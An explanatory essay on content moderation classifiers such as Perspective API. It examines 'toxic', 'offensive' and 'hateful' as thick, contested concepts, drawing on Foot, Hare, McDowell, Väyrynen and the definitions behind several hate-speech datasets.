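# Toxic, Offensive, Hateful: Content Moderation Classifiers and Thick Concepts

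## Thick concepts, and how a classifier is built to apply one

A content moderation classifier is a program that takes a piece of text, such as a comment under a news story, and outputs a judgement on whether it is "toxic", "offensive", "hateful" or something similar. Publishers and social media companies use these programs because people post far more than human moderators can read. Calling a remark hateful both describes and condemns it, and philosophers call a concept that does both a thick concept. People with different values often disagree about which remarks such a word fits, and this disagreement affects whether a program can learn to apply it reliably.

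### Thick and thin

Words such as "cruel" and "rude" express thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate, whereas "bad", "good" and "wrong" express thin concepts, which evaluate with little or no description. If someone says that Anna did a bad thing, the listener learns little beyond the speaker's disapproval. Anna may have lied to her sister or parked across a driveway. If the speaker says instead that Anna did something cruel, the listener can infer that somebody suffered and that Anna meant it or didn't care. Calling an act rude also describes it, since on the philosopher Philippa Foot's account a rude act causes offence by indicating a lack of respect.

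Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in his 1985 book *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* describes the two features he gave. A thick concept is "guided by the world", meaning that whether it applies depends on how things are. Nobody can correctly call an anonymous gift to a hospital cruel just because they dislike the giver. A thick concept is also "action-guiding", meaning that when it applies, somebody often has a reason to act, for example to stop, apologise or (in moderation) delete the comment. R. M. Hare had already drawn much the same distinction in 1952, between "primarily" and "secondarily" evaluative words, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* points out.

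The two marks don't sort words neatly. Moral realists, who believe in objective facts about value, say that "bad" is guided by the world too, since it applies only where something really is bad. It is probably safer to ask how much non-evaluative description a word carries, which some philosophers treat as a matter of degree. Philosophers also dispute whether that description can be separated from the evaluation at all. Many thick concepts also belong to a particular culture. "Chaste" has a use only where people hold, or can at least imagine holding, a certain sexual morality.

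### Toxic, offensive, hateful

"Toxic", "offensive" and "hateful" all seem to express thick concepts, though there is room for doubt about each. Disliking a bus company doesn't make its timetable hateful, and a moderator who agrees that a comment is hateful has accepted a reason to act on it.

"Toxic" is a metaphor. Poisons harm organisms at measurable doses, and it isn't obvious how much of that applies to comments. Anna Gibson, Niall Docherty and Tarleton Gillespie interviewed volunteer moderators of Facebook groups and found no consistent meaning for the word. According to Iyer (2024), in *Examining the Use of the Words “Health” and “Toxicity” in Content Moderation*, the moderators applied it to single exchanges, to users and to whole groups. One moderator, from Mexico, associated it with masculinity, and another knew it only as a word for bad romantic relationships. A metaphor can become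 an ordinary thick word, and perhaps this one is doing so. If it hasn't, "toxic" is thinner than it looks, a technical-sounding way of saying that a comment is bad for the conversation.

The Stanford entry leaves open whether "affective" terms such as "admirable" and "contemptible" work like standard thick terms, and "offensive" looks like one of these affective terms. It may only report that people were offended, which is a factual claim a survey could settle. But ordinary usage suggests that it means more than this, because one can say without contradiction that people took offence at something that wasn't offensive. A person labelling a comment may be answering either "Did this bother me?" or "Would anyone be right to be bothered?" Two people who answer different questions can give opposite labels without disagreeing.

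"Hateful" may describe only the writer's motive. If so, the text alone will rarely show whether the word applies, because a bored teenager can copy out a slur without hating anyone, and a person full of hatred can write a measured paragraph about immigration statistics. Official definitions tend to avoid this problem. The United Nations' working definition of hate speech, which *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) quotes, covers communication that attacks or disparages people "on the basis of identity factors". This describes what the words do and to whom, although "on the basis of" arguably still refers partly to motive. The UN adds that international law has no universally agreed definition.

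### Contested concepts

In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie gave the standard account of why some disagreements about words don't end. Two people who argue over whether a picture is in oils or tempera agree on what the terms mean, so an expert can settle the question. If they argue over whether it is a work of art, they may disagree about the proper use of "work of art" itself. Gallie called a concept essentially contested if its proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes" among its users about that use. Such a concept must evaluate something that has several parts, which different people can rank differently, and that can change with circumstances. Each side must also know that others contest its use of the concept. One of his examples is democracy, which one party may understand mainly as the majority's power to remove a government and another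 mainly as active participation at every level.

Vagueness is different from contestedness. Two people may not know whether to call a man of 1.80 metres tall, but they agree that only height counts, and neither would lose anything by adopting a convention that "tall" begins at 1.85. A convention about "democracy" would favour one side of the dispute. A word can easily have both problems, and Gallie described contested concepts as "persistently vague" because one proper use doesn't reliably show what the next will be. His full account fits the moderation words only loosely. He had in mind concepts that credit somebody with an achievement and are handed down from an exemplar that all sides revere, and toxicity has no such exemplar. This section needs only the looser idea that competent speakers dispute a word because they hold different values. For instance, one reader may think that tone matters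 most in a comment, while another cares more about how vulnerable its target is.

### From a comment to a decision

Suppose a local newspaper runs a story about a new cycle lane, and a reader writes underneath: "Cyclists are parasites. They pay nothing for the roads and then moan about them." The newspaper wants a program that can deal with comments like this.

The editors first have to choose a concept, and they choose "toxic". The comment probably wouldn't count as "hateful", since few people consider cyclists a group that needs protection from hatred, but it might well count as "toxic".

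Next they need a written definition, and here the value judgements become specific. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, work through a neighbouring case, text that demeans social groups. They pick the groups to consider, then list observable patterns of language, such as likening a group to an animal or a disease. The comment about cyclists comes close to that pattern, so on such a definition the verdict would turn largely on whether cyclists are on the list of groups. The newspaper settles for something simpler: a comment is toxic if it insults people instead of answering them. (The comment does a bit of both.)

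Raters, the people who label comments for a dataset, then apply the definition. Someone has to choose them. Wallach and colleagues consider sociolinguists, members of the groups concerned, and crowdworkers, who cost the least but may need more training. Someone also has to decide whether the raters see only the comment or also the article and the replies. Suppose five raters read only the comment, and three mark it toxic.

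Most training methods require one label per comment, so the editors choose a rule for combining the five labels. A majority vote gives "toxic". An average gives 0.6, which preserves the split. A rule that requires four votes out of five gives "not toxic". None of these rules is neutral, and the majority rule leaves no record of the two dissenting labels.

The comment and its label join many thousands of others, and an engineer trains a model on them. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to the labels. A classifier of this kind is given the texts and labels but not the definition, so it learns whatever patterns of wording go with the label "toxic" in that collection. The engineer chooses which comments go into the collection and how much of the surrounding conversation the model gets as input.

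A year later another reader posts the same words about cyclists, and the model outputs a score of 0.74. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, gives scores like this. Its documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, describes the score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the comment as having the attribute being scored. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, object that the scores correspond neither to how many people agree nor to how common toxic comments are, because Jigsaw normalised them against a set that was half toxic.

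The difference can be large. Suppose that 0.74 really is an accurate probability on an evenly split set, and that only 5% of the newspaper's comments are toxic. By Bayes' rule the odds that a comment with this score is toxic are then

(0.74 / 0.26) × (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.15,

which is a probability of about 13%.

The editors also set a threshold, the score above which the program flags a comment. It flags the remark about cyclists at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.8. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often used thresholds such as 0.7 without reporting them.

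Finally, the newspaper has to decide what happens to a flagged comment. It could delete the comment, queue it for a human moderator or ask the writer to reconsider before posting. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists feedback to commenters, help for moderators and filters for readers as uses of its scores. How good the classifier needs to be depends on this choice, because a score that justifies human review may fall far short of justifying automatic deletion.

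### Reliable, valid, or only one of them

Social scientists have long had to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as social class or political ideology, and their vocabulary fits the newspaper's problem well. The construct is the explicitly defined version of the concept. The operationalization is the procedure that turns the construct into labels or numbers, which here covers the raters, the combining rule, the trained model and the threshold. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this vocabulary to debates about algorithmic fairness, along with the criteria of reliability and validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures the intended construct.

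A measure can be perfectly reliable without being valid. If the newspaper used a program that counts swear words from a fixed list, the program would always give the comment about cyclists a zero and "This bloody cycle lane is bloody brilliant" a two. It would reliably measure swearing, but the editors asked for something else.

Jacobs and Wallach describe a real case with the same structure. American health programmes tried to identify the patients with the greatest care needs by predicting whose care would cost the most. Costs are easy to record consistently, but they also depend on access to care. Black patients had incurred lower costs than white patients with comparable needs, and in one model that researchers examined, only 18% of the patients selected for extra help were Black.

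With human raters, reliability depends largely on whether different people give the same label. Jacobs and Wallach set this agreement aside as less relevant to quantitative models, but it can't be set aside in moderation, because the model learns from the raters' labels. Raters who agree could still be like the swear-word counter, consistent without being valid. Five raters from the same office, with the same politics, may agree on nearly everything and overlook the same things.

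Validity is even harder to establish for a contested concept. Wallach and colleagues note that abstract concepts have no directly observable, universally accepted set of right answers to check a measurement against. Jacobs and Wallach think one operationalization is unlikely to capture all of a construct that people understand in several conflicting ways. They advise stating which understanding is in use and testing the measurement against that one. On this approach, whether an insult to cyclists should count as toxic is a question of values, which the editors can argue about with their readers. Once the editors have decided that such insults count, they can measure whether the raters and the model pick them out.

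The split doesn't make the second half value-free. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) describes how psychologists tried to replace the thick concept of intelligence with a statistical quantity, the factor common to scores on many mental tasks. Researchers still had to choose which tasks and domains mattered, and those choices affected the people they tested. Likewise, a newspaper that defines "toxic" in technical terms has made its value judgement in the definition, where readers are less likely to notice it.

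### Perspective API

Much of the evidence about how these classifiers work in practice comes from Perspective, which Jigsaw launched in 2017 after a collaboration with Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia. Perspective returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1, along with scores for narrower attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack. It was free, took about a tenth of a second to respond and eventually covered 18 languages. At its peak it processed 500 million requests a day, and publishers including the *New York Times* and Vox Media built it into their comment systems.

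Hartmann and colleagues searched for research that used or studied Perspective and found 241 papers. Eighteen were general critiques. They sorted the other 223 by what the researchers did with it:

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a baseline when testing systems that detect abuse | 83 |
| To evaluate the outputs of language models, or the prompts used to test them | 61 |
| To measure toxicity in studies of online discussion | 50 |
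| To filter the text that language models learn from | 29 |

The 140 papers in the last three rows used Perspective as their measuring instrument, so any error in it could pass into the findings or into the models trained on the filtered text. Hartmann and colleagues attribute its popularity partly to price and Google's name, and partly to habit, because once enough studies had used it, others used it to keep their results comparable.

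Jigsaw will close Perspective after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It offers no direct help with moving to another tool, and explains that demand for a standalone product of this kind has fallen. Jigsaw published model documentation, training data and its own bias tests, which few commercial providers have done, and outside researchers then had ten years to look for faults. Hartmann and colleagues warn against reading the long list of known faults as proof that Perspective was worse than its closed competitors, since nobody outside those companies can inspect their classifiers in the same way.

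## Can a thick word be applied correctly without sharing its values?

Jigsaw trained Perspective on comments and labels, without building in any account of what makes toxicity bad. Philosophers have long argued about whether a person in a similar position, who doesn't share the values behind a thick word and perhaps can't even see their point, could still learn to apply the word correctly. If a description free of value judgements can pick out everything the word fits, that person probably could, and a program might too. If people have to make value judgements to tell what the word fits, the task looks much harder.

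### Foot's inference and Hare's reply

In 1958 Philippa Foot argued that a plain description can be enough to establish that something is rude. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, her inference has a single premise:

> x causes offence by indicating lack of respect.
> So x is rude.

Foot thought it inconsistent to accept the premise and deny the conclusion, because part of what "rude" means is that anything fitting the premise is rude. But calling something rude also condemns it, so she seemed to have found a valid step from a factual claim to an evaluation, a kind of step that the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume had ruled out.

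R. M. Hare replied in 1963, using racial and ethnic slurs as examples, that inferences of this form go wrong when they contain words whose values one rejects. The Stanford entry makes the same point with the argument that a dance is an overt sexual display, so it is lewd, so it is bad in a certain way. If both steps were valid, anyone who agreed that the dance was an overt sexual display would have to condemn it. But many people accept the description without condemning the dance, and they aren't contradicting themselves. At most, they have to accept that the dance is "lewd" in scare quotes, without the disapproval. Hare's followers say the same about "rude".

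Slurs may be a special case, so it matters that "lewd" can stand in for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance* (2025) compares two sentences. The first neutrally describes a woman named Isolde as chaste, leaving open whether chastity is good, and at least some speakers find it acceptable. The second replaces "chaste" with an ethnic slur and sounds notably worse. The contempt in a slur is harder to set aside than the approval in "chaste", so an argument based only on slurs might not apply to thick words.

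Foot argued that a word can apply to something even if a person refuses to use it. Someone may agree that a fruit is a dried plum and refuse to call it a prune, but it is still a prune. Similarly, a dance may be lewd even if some people won't call it that, and they may merely dislike the word. On this view, a moderator who finds the word "toxic" prissy could still flag the right comments, as long as someone gave him the description that goes with it.

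Even if Foot was right, she showed only that a certain description is sufficient for rudeness. A moderator who has to find all the rude comments, and no others, needs a description that is both necessary and sufficient. It may also be impossible to recognise a "lack of respect" without some view of how much respect people are owed.

### McDowell's outsider

John McDowell's 1981 paper "Non-cognitivism and Rule-Following" is the usual source for the argument that no such description exists. Croom, in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, illustrates the view McDowell rejected with an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. An imaginary tribe, the Kumi, call an act "gopa" when someone kills an outsider in the face of danger. They first observe that an act fits this description, and then they glory in it. On this view, a visiting anthropologist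 who found the killings repellent could still use the word correctly, since she would only have to check who died and how dangerous it was.

McDowell doubted that value words really work like this. His argument, often called the disentangling argument, concerns a word's extension, which is everything the word correctly applies to. In the Stanford entry's reconstruction it runs:

1. If an evaluative concept divides into an evaluation and a non-evaluative description with the same extension, then someone could master the extension without understanding the evaluation.
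2. Nobody can master the extension without understanding the evaluation.
3. So the concept doesn't divide in this way.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so an opponent has to reject one of them. McDowell supported the second premise by imagining an outsider in a close-knit community that has its own conception of some virtue. The outsider sees which acts the members praise but doesn't understand why they admire them. McDowell thought that the outsider couldn't work out how the members would apply their word for the virtue to new cases.

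Croom tests this on "courageous", which he takes to describe strength and determination in the face of conflict. A man who resolutely slaps every crying baby in a hospital room so that he can read in peace arguably shows both, but nobody would call him courageous. One could add that the determination must be appropriate, but then the outsider needs to know what is appropriate, which is a matter of evaluation. Margaret Little makes a similar point about cruelty. Kicking a dog can be cruel, and so can forgetting to invite someone to a party. A doctor performing a spinal tap causes more pain than the forgetful host but isn't cruel.

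New facts can also reverse a verdict. In an example from Kirchin's *Thick Evaluation* (2017), refusing to share chocolate with a young child who badly wants some might be cruel, but it can be kind if the chocolate would rot her teeth. If someone has just hurt her feelings, it might be kinder to share after all. Similarly, the remark that cyclists are parasites reads differently if its writer is a cyclist parodying angry drivers, and differently again if a driver killed a cyclist on that road last week.

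### From the outsider to shapelessness

The outsider might fail because he is slow, or because the community has too many unwritten exceptions to learn in a lifetime. McDowell suggested, more radically, that there may be no non-evaluative pattern for him to find, a claim philosophers call shapelessness. On this view, cruel things have their cruelty in common, but nobody can state what unites them without using an evaluative word.

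Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that this was McDowell's main point. On this reading, McDowell was writing about evaluation in general, including thin words such as "good", and wasn't especially interested in separating thick concepts into parts. Roberts also explains how values can be shapeless and still depend on the facts. Most philosophers accept that two things can't differ in value unless they differ in some other respect. If two comments have the same words, writer, audience and history, then either both are hateful or neither is. But this only means that every difference in verdict comes with some difference in the facts. The hateful comments could still have no factual pattern, however many of them one listed.

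In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen separates two claims. The weaker one is that no non-evaluative pattern is part of an evaluative word's meaning. Such a pattern could still exist undiscovered, much as people used the word "water" competently before anyone knew about H2O. The stronger claim is that the things the word applies to aren't unified by any non-evaluative similarity that people could understand independently of the word, whether or not that similarity is part of its meaning. Only the stronger claim is a problem for a classifier, because a classifier can use a pattern that isn't part of the word's meaning.

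The evidence for the stronger claim is thin. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for it in the literature. Kirchin has reason to welcome one, since he thinks that thick concepts can't be separated into parts, but he concludes that the usual argument begs the question. An outsider is bound to fail only if there are infinitely many ways for an act to be kind, because a finite number could eventually be listed. Examples such as the chocolate are meant to show that there are infinitely many, but a few reversals don't prove that the reversals never end. People who believe they never end seem to believe it because they already doubt that a description could capture kindness. Kirchin settles for the more modest claim that evaluative concepts could be shapeless.

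Väyrynen also questions whether the outsider's trouble has anything to do with values. Saying what all painful experiences have in common without using the idea of pain is probably no easier than doing the same for cruelty, yet "painful" isn't an evaluative word. Even "horse" and "red" have resisted definition in independent terms. If many ordinary words can't be fully captured in such terms, the fact that "cruel" can't be either isn't evidence that its evaluative side is responsible.

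Fixing the context removes some of the difficulty. What counts as old differs between redwoods and bumblebees, so we shouldn't expect all old things to have an age in common. Within a single conversation about redwoods, though, the old ones do follow a pattern. Väyrynen thinks many evaluative words behave similarly. Once it is settled how far a person may put her own happiness before a greater happiness for others, the selfish acts are those that exceed the limit. A philosophy department that has decided how to weigh clarity, originality and rigour can identify good philosophers for its purposes well enough to hire one.

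A newspaper's written policy on toxic comments could perhaps fix a context in the same way. But Väyrynen adds that some contexts fail to settle a standard, and that people may dispute which standard is right. He suspects that much of what philosophers call essential contestability, in Gallie's sense, is disagreement about which standard is right. For a moderation word, this would mean that a pattern exists once the editors choose a standard, and that people disagree about which one to choose.

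### Separating the parts while letting values decide

The disentangling argument is often used against separability, the claim that a thick concept divides into a descriptive part and an evaluative part. Roberts shows that it defeats only Hare's version of that claim. On Hare's account, an act is tactful if it has some descriptive feature T and is good because it has T. Anyone who calls one thing good for being T must, to be consistent, call other T things good too. T alone then determines which acts are tactful, so an outsider who could spot T would apply the word correctly in every case. If outsiders can't do this, Hare's account is wrong, but the concept might still divide into descriptive and evaluative parts in some other way.

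In *From Thick to Thin*, Elstein and Hurka (2009) proposed two ways in which description and evaluation can be separate parts of a thick word's meaning while the evaluation still helps to determine what the word applies to. The Stanford entry quotes both. Their first example is "distributively just". They suggest that a distribution is just if it is good and has certain properties, as a distribution, that make any distribution with those properties good. The definition doesn't specify the properties. An egalitarian may have equal shares in mind, and someone else shares in proportion to effort. Both understand the word and know that it concerns how things are shared out, but neither can tell which distributions are just until they have decided what makes a distribution good.

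One could treat "hateful" in the same way. A remark would be hateful if it were bad and had certain properties that make any remark bad. These properties would involve hostility towards people as members of a group. A moderator could use this definition to narrow down which properties to look for, but would still have to decide whether a joke about the English belongs in the same category as a joke about refugees.

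Elstein and Hurka's second pattern puts another evaluation inside the description. An act is courageous, roughly, if it is good because the agent accepts harm or risk to himself for the sake of goods that outweigh the harm. Nobody can apply this definition without a view about which goals are good and how good they are. The definition also handles the case of the man in the hospital, since he risks little and a quiet read isn't worth much.

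On these analyses, the first premise of the disentangling argument is false as a general claim about separability, because a concept can have separate parts without having a descriptive part that matches its extension. The second premise can still hold in a weaker form. On Roberts's interpretation of the first pattern, some set of non-evaluative properties makes an act tactful whenever it occurs, although the meaning of "tactful" doesn't specify that set. An outsider could in principle discover it, but is very unlikely to do so without relying on the insiders' evaluations. A program trained on a million labelled comments may be more likely to discover it than a single anthropologist.

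Roberts constructs another analysis, on which a concept is both separable and shapeless. On this analysis, an act is tactful if it is of some general descriptive type and is good because of properties that come with being of that type, but those properties form no pattern across tactful acts. Whether a concept is separable is therefore a different question from whether it is shapeless. According to Roberts, people who reject separability ultimately differ from those who accept it in believing that calling an act tactful is itself an evaluation, and not a way of calling it good. A classifier's scores can't help settle this disagreement, since two moderators on opposite sides of it could flag exactly the same comments.

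### The pattern argument

In "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000), which Roberts cites, Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that a word learnt from finitely many cases must track some pattern. Children hear "cruel" applied to a limited number of acts, then apply it to new ones and largely agree with other speakers about them. If cruel acts had nothing in common that a learner could detect, it would be hard to explain how anyone learns the word or why speakers apply it alike to new cases.

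A defender of shapelessness can reply that the learners detect an evaluative pattern, the cruelty of the acts, because they come to share their teachers' concerns. This may be true, but it leaves open how they detect cruelty in a new case. Presumably they notice that somebody cried, or that somebody else laughed. If facts like these reliably lead them to the right answer, the facts may seem to contain the pattern.

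An intermediate position is also possible. Väyrynen points out that several rough rules of the form "other things being equal, acts like this are cruel" could hold at once, even if no non-evaluative similarity unites them. A learner with enough of these rules would do well on most cases and badly on a case that none of them covered, much as a trained classifier seems to.

In 2006, Marcello Guarini made an early attempt to test such claims by training small neural networks to classify cases of killing and letting die as morally acceptable or unacceptable, using examples but no stated moral principles. Such experiments can show that a system can extend a moral distinction to new cases without an explicit rule. They don't easily settle whether a non-evaluative pattern exists, partly because someone who already understands the morality of killing has to choose and code the cases. Including an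 agent's motive as an input, for example, gives the network a hint that motives matter.

### What each view predicts for a classifier

Hare, McDowell, and Elstein and Hurka wrote about people, so applying their views to classifiers takes some extrapolation. The table gives the predictions that seem to follow. A feature label records whether a comment has some described feature, such as naming an ethnic group, and a verdict label records whether the comment is hateful.

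| View | Transfer to new datasets, speakers and periods | Recovering verdicts from feature labels | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description alone fixes the extension (Hare) | Good, as long as the word keeps its descriptive meaning | Possible with the right features | Possible even between people with opposed values |
| Values select the features that count (Elstein and Hurka) | Good among people with the same values, poor elsewhere | Possible once somebody supplies the values | High within an outlook, lower across outlooks |
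| There is no non-evaluative pattern (McDowell) | Poor on new kinds of case, even among people with the same values | Never complete, however many features one adds | High within an outlook, lower across outlooks |

Agreement is the least useful of these tests for deciding between McDowell and his critics. If conservatives and progressives each agree among themselves about which comments are hateful, but the two groups disagree with each other, that counts against Hare's view and fits the other two views equally well. Even Hare could say that the groups attach different descriptive meanings to the same word.

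Feature labels separate the views better. On Hare's view, someone who knows all the relevant descriptive facts about a comment can calculate the verdict. Elstein and Hurka would expect the calculation to need something more, such as a list of the groups whose members deserve protection, and would expect that list to differ between communities. If McDowell was right, the calculation will still go wrong on some comments even with this addition. Researchers who collect features and verdicts separately can look for these errors, although they can't prove that one more feature wouldn't have removed them.

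The most important test for a newspaper is transfer, because it wants its classifier to work on next year's comments. Shapelessness and Elstein and Hurka's view lead to different predictions about transfer only when the values stay the same and the cases change. If a classifier fails on comments from another decade, people's values may have shifted, which is compatible with Elstein and Hurka's view. Failures on new kinds of comment about which the original raters still agree with one another would be stronger evidence for shapelessness. Errors on dialect might be examples, but they may have more ordinary causes, such as too few examples of the dialect in the training data.

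### Whether a classifier can stand in for the outsider

Even if a classifier passes all these tests, and so seems to do what McDowell thought the outsider couldn't, the two are a poor comparison. The outsider also sees how insiders apply the word, so training on insiders' labels isn't the main problem. Kirchin imagines her following a friendly insider and writing down the descriptive features of each act. But she is not allowed to draw on her own evaluative concepts or imagine what it is like to be the insider. If she did either and then succeeded, we would naturally conclude that she was becoming an insider.

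McDowell's outsider has only neutral facts to work from, whereas a program that learns from text also has access to how people express their values. Comments are full of words such as "disgusting" and "shameful", and people often say outright what they find wrong with somebody else's remark. A language model learns from a vast body of text before anyone trains it to classify, so it has already processed many arguments over what is cruel or hateful. Whether it understands any of the values in those arguments is a separate question.

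A perfect classifier wouldn't refute shapelessness either, because shapelessness denies only that the things an evaluative word applies to share a similarity people could understand independently of the word. The classifier would be an enormous formula that turned strings of characters into the right verdicts. In one sense the formula would contain no evaluative terms, but its several billion numbers would hardly give people such a similarity. Kirchin similarly concedes, on behalf of those who reject separability, that an insider with unlimited time could convert her understanding of kindness into a complete descriptive list. This doesn't undermine their view, because she would be relying on the concept at every step. Engineers who fit a formula to insiders' labels arguably rely on the insiders in the same way.

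Matching how insiders use a word is also different from applying it correctly. Väyrynen notes that competent users of a word can be wrong about what it applies to, and that the argument about the outsider depends on the unstated assumption that they aren't. Elstein and Hurka's analysis allows the same distinction. Predicting how a community uses "just" requires knowing what its members think makes a distribution good, while knowing which distributions are just requires knowing what actually makes them good. Raters' labels are direct evidence only of how the raters use a word, so a classifier that matched them perfectly would repeat the raters' mistakes.

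A classifier's failure is just as hard to interpret. It may have had too few examples, its raters may have worked from different definitions, or it may not have seen the conversation that made a remark an insult. Blaming the evaluative side of "hateful" would require a comparison, along the lines of Väyrynen's point about "painful". Researchers could train the same model, on the same number of comments, to recognise something equally hard to define but not evaluative, such as whether the writer is in pain. If the model did no better on pain than on hatefulness, its trouble with "hateful" might have little to do with the word being thick.

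## Definitions of toxic, offensive and hateful in the datasets

Before researchers can test whether a machine can learn to apply "hateful", they have to tell raters what counts as hateful. They have written many definitions, which seldom agree. *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity* (Shahi and Majchrzak, 2025) reviewed 140 publications on toxic content and found no common understanding of the terms. Some datasets were published without any definition. Nghiem, Gupta and Morstatter (2024), in *Define Your Terms*, wanted to train a model on definitions as well as labels, and had to ask a paper's authors for a definition when the paper gave none.

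### One comment under six definitions

Suppose a reader comments under the newspaper's story about housing: "Migrants get the council flats and the rest of us get the waiting list." The comment contains no slur or swear word, and it is milder than the remark about cyclists. The table gives one reading of how the comment would be labelled in six influential datasets. *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, 2020) reprints the definitions behind four of them. The row for Founta and colleagues follows a breakdown in *DefVerify* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2024), and the row for OLID, the Offensive Language Identification Dataset, follows the labels that Nghiem and colleagues list.

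| Dataset | What the definition describes | What it leaves to the rater's values | Verdict on the comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy (2016) | Slurs, stereotypes and attacks aimed at a minority | Whether criticism is well founded, whether a hashtag is "problematic" | Depends on how the council allocates flats |
| Davidson and colleagues (2017) | Hatred of a group, or an intention to insult or humiliate its members | What is derogatory, and where "offensive" ends and "hateful" begins | Probably neither |
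| Founta and colleagues (2018) | Hatred or insults directed at certain groups | What amounts to an insult | Probably normal |
| OLID (2019) | Whether an insult has a target | What amounts to an insult | Probably not offensive |
| Hateval (2019) | A list of themes and kinds of attack | What disparages or denigrates people | Hateful, and aggressive too |
| Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments | Whether people are likely to leave the discussion | What is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable | Depends on how the two conditions combine |

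The complaint about a waiting list gets its harshest label under the definitions for Hateval, a set of 9,000 tweets about immigrants and women, where it counts as aggressive hate speech. Hateval's list of what counts as hate speech against immigrants includes describing people of some background as competitors for government resources, which is almost exactly what the comment does. Raters also had to mark whether a hateful tweet was aggressive, and one sign of aggression was frustration at the privileged treatment that the government supposedly gives immigrants.

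Fortuna and colleagues recommend explicit definitions like Hateval's over vaguer ones, and raters can apply its list with less guesswork. But the list already reflects a decision to put resentment over housing in the same category as likening immigrants to animals. Someone who considers the housing comment ordinary politics would object to the list, even if the raters applied it correctly.

Waseem and Hovy also give a list, with eleven conditions, several of which require raters to judge the quality of an argument. Criticising a minority counts as hate speech if the criticism lacks a "well founded argument", and so does distorting views on a minority with unfounded claims. If migrants in this town really did get most of the flats, the comment might meet neither condition. To check, the rater would need the council's housing records, which neither the rater nor the classifier has.

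Davidson and colleagues wanted to separate hate speech from merely offensive language, so they made the two labels mutually exclusive. They explain that people often use highly offensive terms "in a qualitatively different manner", without saying what the difference is. Raters evidently thought the difference mattered, because 77.4% of the tweets were labelled offensive and only 5.8% hate speech. Fortuna and colleagues repeat other researchers' objection that the offensive label doesn't specify who is offended. OLID partly avoids this problem by not requiring a victim. One of its labels is "untargeted insult", which presumably covers little more than swearing.

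### Jigsaw's "and" and "or"

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive people out of a discussion. Most of the evaluation is in the adjectives. "Rude" was Foot's example of a word that both describes and condemns, and "unreasonable" is thinner. The second half of the definition is a prediction about behaviour, which somebody could in principle check by counting the people who leave. But it doesn't specify which people, and among ten thousand readers almost any comment will make somebody leave.

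The wording requires both conditions, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, the raters' scheme required only one. Raters could mark a comment toxic because it was rude or because they expected it to drive people away.

Two kinds of comment are toxic under the rating scheme but not under the published definition. One is an insult that doesn't make anyone leave, such as those that friends on a football forum may exchange for years. The other is a courteous comment that may still drive people away, such as a thousand words on drainage law that one man posts under every story.

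The gap could be large. Suppose that of 1,000 comments, 100 are rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, 80 are likely to make people leave, and 50 are both. The published definition makes 50 comments toxic. The rating scheme makes

100 + 80 − 50 = 130

comments toxic. A model that learnt these labels perfectly would be wrong about 80 of the 130 comments it flagged, judged by the definition that its users had read. These numbers are invented, and the real overlap may be much greater. The comment about council flats is a plausible case of the difference, since a rater may see nothing rude in it and still expect a migrant reader to give up on the discussion.

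Jigsaw's labels have other inconsistencies. Jigsaw released the Wikipedia comments for a public competition, with the labels toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. Fortuna and colleagues understood the last five to be types of toxicity, but found 301 comments labelled as insults and 22 as threats that didn't have the toxic label. They couldn't find definitions for the competition's labels, and assumed that Perspective's definitions applied.

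Some evidence also counts against the idea that toxic comments drive people away. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025), cited by Hartmann and colleagues, found that removing toxic content from people's social media feeds caused them to spend less time there, consume less content and see fewer advertisements. Earlier observational studies found that hostility towards an opposing group was the strongest predictor of shares on Facebook and retweets on Twitter, and that toxic conversations on Twitter tended to grow larger and deeper than others.

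This damages the definition less than it seems to, because time spent on a platform isn't the same as staying in a discussion. Somebody can leave one argument in disgust and scroll on to another. The total can also rise while some people leave, if those who stay to argue post enough. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the same content repels some readers and engages others, so a single effect on "people" can't be a property of the text. That seems right, and it matters to the newspaper, which may care more about who leaves than about how long the remaining readers spend on the page.

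### What philosophers mean by hate speech

Philosophers and legal scholars haven't settled on a definition of hate speech that dataset creators could borrow. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Hate Speech*, Luvell Anderson and Michael Barnes say the term both picks out a class of expressions and marks them as candidates for censure. They group definitions under four headings taken from the legal scholar Robert Post: the harm the speech does, the words it uses, the ideas it conveys and its effect on people's dignity.

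The choice of definition affects even fairly simple cases. At least one country has punished, or tried to punish, "Arabs out of France" as hate speech. Anderson and Barnes compare it with a politer sentence with roughly the same content, "Only French Nationals should occupy France". A definition based on words excludes both, because neither contains a slur, though it may include a slur that members of the targeted group use among themselves. A definition based on ideas treats the two sentences alike. A harm-based definition includes the politer one only if it is likely to create a hostile or intimidating environment. On Jeremy Waldron's dignity-based account, hate speech undermines people's standing as social equals. Arguably both sentences do this, but so might a good deal of contentious political speech. Post thinks a definition has to be justified by what it achieves.

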